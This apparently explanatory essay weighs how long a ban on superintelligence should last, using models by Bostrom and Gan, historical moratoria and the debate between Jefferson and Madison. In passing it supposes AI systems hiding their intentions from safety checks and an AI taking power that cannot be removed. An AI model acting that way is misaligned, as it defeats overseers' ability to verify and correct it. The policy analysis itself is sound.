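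Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a ban could last. According to *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from If Anyone Builds It, researchers would probably find much cheaper ways to build AI eventually, or somebody would get around the inspectors. Governments might be able to prevent this with draconian control over what people think and do. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject a permanent ban even if it didn't require such control, because they want humanity's descendants to be free to explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

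They propose using the time to make people more intelligent through biotechnology. They hope for researchers clever enough never to expect an engineering project to finish on time unless it really would. Such researchers might be able to align a superintelligence at the first attempt.

This plan needs a ban that lasts for decades. If scientists enhanced intelligence by altering or selecting embryos, they would first have to develop the method, and the first children born from it would then need about 25 years to grow up and become researchers. A ban with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 67% chance of lasting forty years, and one with a 2% chance has a 45% chance. The yearly risk would have to be about 0.26% for the ban to have a 90% chance of lasting that long.

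The enhanced researchers would be better at both building AI and making it safe, and some of them might not be cautious. Everyone else would have to decide whether to trust people whose reasoning they couldn't follow. This is a bit like the alignment problem, although the researchers would be human.

### Reasons never to build it

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody could ever guarantee that a superintelligence was safe. In a podcast interview described in *Why They Disagree* (2025), he argued that controlling one permanently would be like writing the most complex program in history without a single bug, then keeping it that way for a century or more while it rewrote itself. He said mathematical proofs can make errors less likely but can't rule them out, and that there would be no second chance.

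If Yampolskiy is right that superintelligence can never be certain to be safe, a ban that ends only with that certainty should never end. But people accept small risks of disaster from other technologies, so it is more useful to ask whether the risk from superintelligence could become smaller than the risks of going without it. A permanent ban would also have to work for centuries without a serious failure, which no human institution has done.

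The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes the best case for staying without superintelligence in *The choice before us* (2025), the last chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that even if everything went well, machines would think, plan, decide and create for people, who would become "spoiled children". Humans last shared the Earth with other minds that spoke and made tools about 40,000 years ago, before the Neanderthals died out, at least partly because of us. Aguirre thinks people can have AI tools for medicine and research without building a successor species.

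He would let AI's general ability stay at roughly the human level, so he is not asking for dismantlement. He doesn't ask for that limit to be permanent, and he thinks people could still choose to go further if they later had strong safety guarantees and had discussed the matter worldwide.

Sigal Samuel raises a related worry in Vox, that even a perfectly good and all-knowing AI might leave so little room for human choice that life would lose its meaning. This is a better reason for permanence than the fear of an accident, because safety research could not resolve it. But people disagree about what makes life meaningful. Nick Bostrom argued in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia* that human life could still have meaning after superintelligence had solved most practical problems. If this is a question of values, it is hard to see why the generation that imposed the ban should settle it for later generations.

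### What delay costs the living

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. Safe superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give people about 1,400 years. If building it has a chance x of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy when

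(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk of catastrophe falls to

(m − n) / (m + r)

where m is a person's yearly risk of dying before superintelligence, n is the yearly risk afterwards, and r is the rate at which research reduces the danger. Bostrom sets m at 2.5% and n at 0.07%. If research removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year (r is then about 0.105), people should wait until the risk is down to about 19%. The table shows how long that takes from different starting points.

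| Danger removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Build now | Build now | Build now | Build now |
| 1% | Build now | Build now | Build now | 14 years |
| 10% | Build now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

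Long delays make sense here only if the danger is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice in the model is never to build superintelligence when the risk is 50% or more and research can't reduce it. If the risk is 80% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to wait 76 years. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky could therefore accept Bostrom's framework and still support a very long ban. But if life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life now, building immediately is again the best choice at a constant risk of 50%.

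The death rate matters just as much. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out to the 0.75% a year that Carlsmith uses, less than a third of the 2.5% in Bostrom's model. The model spreads deaths evenly over the years people have left, although most people die in old age. At a death rate of 0.75%, the best delay for a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth a year would be about 11 years instead of 8 months. In practice it would be a little shorter, because today's population would age during the wait and its death rate would rise.

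Bostrom would prefer to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it fully, because he expects researchers to learn most by studying the finished system. Dismantling it would take that system away from them. He also points out that better medicine could reduce the number of deaths caused by waiting. If age-related decline were about to slow by 90% without superintelligence, a 50-year delay would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year delay does today.

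The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people care about. Häggström expects that if you offered ordinary people a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone in 2030, most would think you were mad. He is also angry that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a total ban, so Häggström asks for the informed consent of a solid majority.

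Averages can also hide how unevenly years of life are distributed. A treatment that killed 97 of every 100 people and gave the other three 1,400 years each would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would approve of it.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argues that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the view as a complete ethics but that it could be part of a more plausible one. He adds that real governments care much more about their present citizens than about people who might live thousands of years from now. The critic answers that politicians would still be horrified if humanity were about to die out painlessly.

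Counting future people can justify a far longer delay. In 2003 Bostrom argued that delaying technology by more than ten million years could be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point. But this argument supports waiting until superintelligence is safe, not giving it up permanently, because if superintelligence would greatly improve the lives of vast numbers of future people, never building it would be a great loss to them.

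### What a long ban would take to enforce

Bostrom thinks a strong system of control is one way a pause could go wrong. In 2023 the AI researchers Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose made this risk central to their case against an indefinite ban. Barnett noted that governments can't even stop one another from becoming tax havens, and AI would be worth far more to a country that defied a ban. He thought that enforcing a ban on every country for more than a few decades would probably require a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join. As training became cheaper, officials would also have to control what people published and what they did with their own computers. Belrose feared that a world government could become a permanent tyranny.

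The damage from a ban might outlast the ban itself. Barnett points out that people in the former East Germany still vote differently from those in the west, decades after its police state collapsed.

But societies have held back other technologies with ordinary laws. Nobody in the United States began building a nuclear power station between 1978 and 2013 because regulation and cost made it unattractive, although it was legal, and the country did not become a police state. Citizens who faced constant surveillance might also abandon an AI ban before they accepted tyranny. Barnett's argument would then show that the ban would fail, which is less frightening than tyranny.

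Power stations are easier to find than software, though, and these examples cover about fifty years. They are fairly encouraging for the forty years that Yudkowsky and Soares might need, but provide very little evidence about a thousand years.

### When temporary halts last

A pause could also become permanent without anyone having planned it. Earlier moratoria have gone both ways.

| Activity and start of halt | Original plan | Result |
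|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Stop until scientists had assessed the risks | Scientists agreed to resume under safety rules in 1975 |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Stop for a year at first | The Soviet Union resumed in 1961; a 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere indefinitely |
| Commercial whaling, 1986 | Reconsider by 1990 | The halt is still in force |
| Human cloning, 1997 | US advisers proposed a ban with a review after three to five years | Congress passed no ban, but dozens of other countries did, mostly with no end date |
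| German nuclear power, 2011 | Suspend longer reactor lifetimes for three months | Parliament voted to close every reactor, and the last ones shut in 2023 |

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. The biologists who called for the moratorium wanted to do the experiments themselves, and within months they met at Asilomar in California to decide how. They could also start with harmless organisms and learn as they went.

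The halts that lasted had fewer powerful people trying to end them. Governments could test bombs underground, and infertile couples had alternatives to cloning. Germany had other sources of electricity, and an earlier government had already agreed to give up nuclear power, so the three-month suspension revived an old policy. AI companies and armies would have much more reason to push for a restart.

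In 2023, Barnett estimated a 10 to 50% chance of laws with no fixed end date that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. He was not predicting that the laws would last forever. His estimate predates the draft treaties of 2025 and the bills of 2026, which make a long ban seem more likely. It also predates three years in which AI became much more capable and far more people came to rely on it, which would make such a ban harder to impose.

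He gave two reasons why a pause might continue by default. Nobody can prove that an AI system is safe if it might be hiding its intentions, so a demand for proof could block a restart for decades. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, lifting it could also cause a sudden leap in AI's abilities, which would make governments even more reluctant to lift it. Dismantlement would weaken the second reason by stopping most of that improvement.

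Bostrom thinks an international prohibition is the kind of pause most likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere else. If one company pauses because it has a lead, its pause ends when a competitor catches up.

He describes two ways in which a single authority could put off superintelligence indefinitely. First, people often care far more about the next few minutes than about later ones, like a swimmer who keeps deciding to get into the cold water in a moment. A government could keep postponing superintelligence in the same way. Second, a government could delay indefinitely even without this bias. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they have time to wait for a safer system. By the time it arrives, a new group has replaced them and also prefers to wait.

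Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, and the decision-makers are 50 years old, with an annual risk of dying of 0.5% that doubles every eight years. By his formula, if they stayed in charge, they would become less patient with age and build superintelligence after about 13 years. If new 50-year-olds kept replacing them, it would take about 24 years. On these assumptions, changing leaders would nearly double the delay but not make it permanent. The delay could become permanent if each group also demanded a higher standard of safety than the last.

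A pause between rivals may be more likely to collapse than to last too long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop training stronger AI but keep adding computing power. The more computing power they have, the faster one could advance in secret, and the less time the other would have to respond. In the paper's main example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a much longer pause, from 2035 to 2040. The paper's figures come from an illustrative scenario, but the mechanism is a good reason to remove chips if a ban has to last for decades.

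### The living and the unborn

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that no generation has the right to bind the next. He calculated from French mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that long. By this standard, an AI ban should expire after 19 years unless the next generation renews it.

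Madison replied that regular expiry would leave dangerous gaps in the law and make property insecure. He also argued that later generations benefit from what earlier ones built, and that if they could repeal a law but don't, they can reasonably be counted as accepting it. This is a good defence of an ordinary ban with no end date, but not of a ban that people can't repeal, because their failure to repeal it wouldn't be evidence that they accepted it.

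But building superintelligence could constrain future generations far more than a ban would. They could rebuild AI after a ban, but they might never be able to remove an AI system that had taken power. Jefferson's principle therefore counts against rushing to build superintelligence as well as against banning it permanently.

It is hard to say whom either choice would harm. A decision this large would change who met whom, and so which children were born. Someone born during a ban could hardly complain that it had made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. The same is true of someone born into a world run by AI. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. One response is to compare the choices each decision leaves to whoever is born, and a ban that people can repeal leaves them more choices.

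Unborn people can't vote on either decision. If living people have to consent on their behalf, it seems reasonable to require broader agreement for building something that may be irreversible than for continuing to wait. Häggström's solid majority would be one such requirement.

### Expiry, review and release

The founders could stop short of permanence by giving the ban an end date, requiring regular reviews, or stating what would have to be true before it ended. An end date and a review differ mainly in what happens if politicians can't agree. Suppose that every 19 years there is a 45% chance that a majority wants to keep the ban, a 20% chance that a majority wants to lift it, and a 35% chance of deadlock. If the ban expires unless a majority renews it, it has about a 4% chance of surviving four such decisions. If it continues unless a majority lifts it, the chance is about 41%.

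An end date is easy to understand and protects people from a ban that has outlived its purpose. But the date arrives whether or not AI has become safe, and a fragile government might let the ban lapse in the middle of a war. Reviews avoid this, but the ban then tends to stay in place through inertia, as ordinary laws do.

Reviewers could use Gan's test, under which another month's pause is worthwhile if what researchers learn reduces the later danger by more than the danger of waiting. After complete dismantlement, waiting would carry almost no danger from AI, so the test would favour it for as long as researchers were learning anything. Reviewers would also have to consider the other drawbacks of delay.

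A ban with release conditions ends when evidence shows that those conditions have been met. The public statement of October 2025 set two conditions, scientific consensus and public support. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a beginner's guide, argues that nobody could show clearly that either condition had been met, so the ban would in practice be permanent. Founders could reduce this problem by defining consensus in advance, for example as the agreement of 80% of a named panel, and by measuring public support in referendums.

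Safety tests would help mostly by showing when to keep the ban. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing catastrophe. A system with a 20% risk would pass three independent tests 51% of the time, compared with 73% for a system with a 10% risk and less than 1% for one with an 80% risk. Three passes would therefore almost rule out an 80% risk but would barely distinguish a 20% risk from a 10% one.

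Whether a ban is lifted depends heavily on who decides, as the whaling moratorium shows. The International Whaling Commission promised to reconsider the moratorium by 1990, using the best scientific advice. Its scientists developed a cautious method for setting catch limits, which the commission accepted in 1994. But many members had come to oppose commercial whaling altogether, and lifting the moratorium required a three-quarters majority. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. If an AI ban worked the same way, governments could keep it in place even after researchers showed that a system was safe, because they had come to oppose such systems altogether.

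That might be a legitimate choice, since safety is not the only reason to refuse superintelligence. Founders could ask a scientific panel to judge safety and let voters decide whether they wanted the technology. They could also have the ban end, say, five years after the panel was satisfied, unless a majority voted to keep it. This would make an accidental permanent ban less likely, but it would give developers a strong reason to pressure the panel. Its members would need to have secure salaries and no financial interest in AI, and to be able to withdraw their approval if new evidence appeared during the five years.
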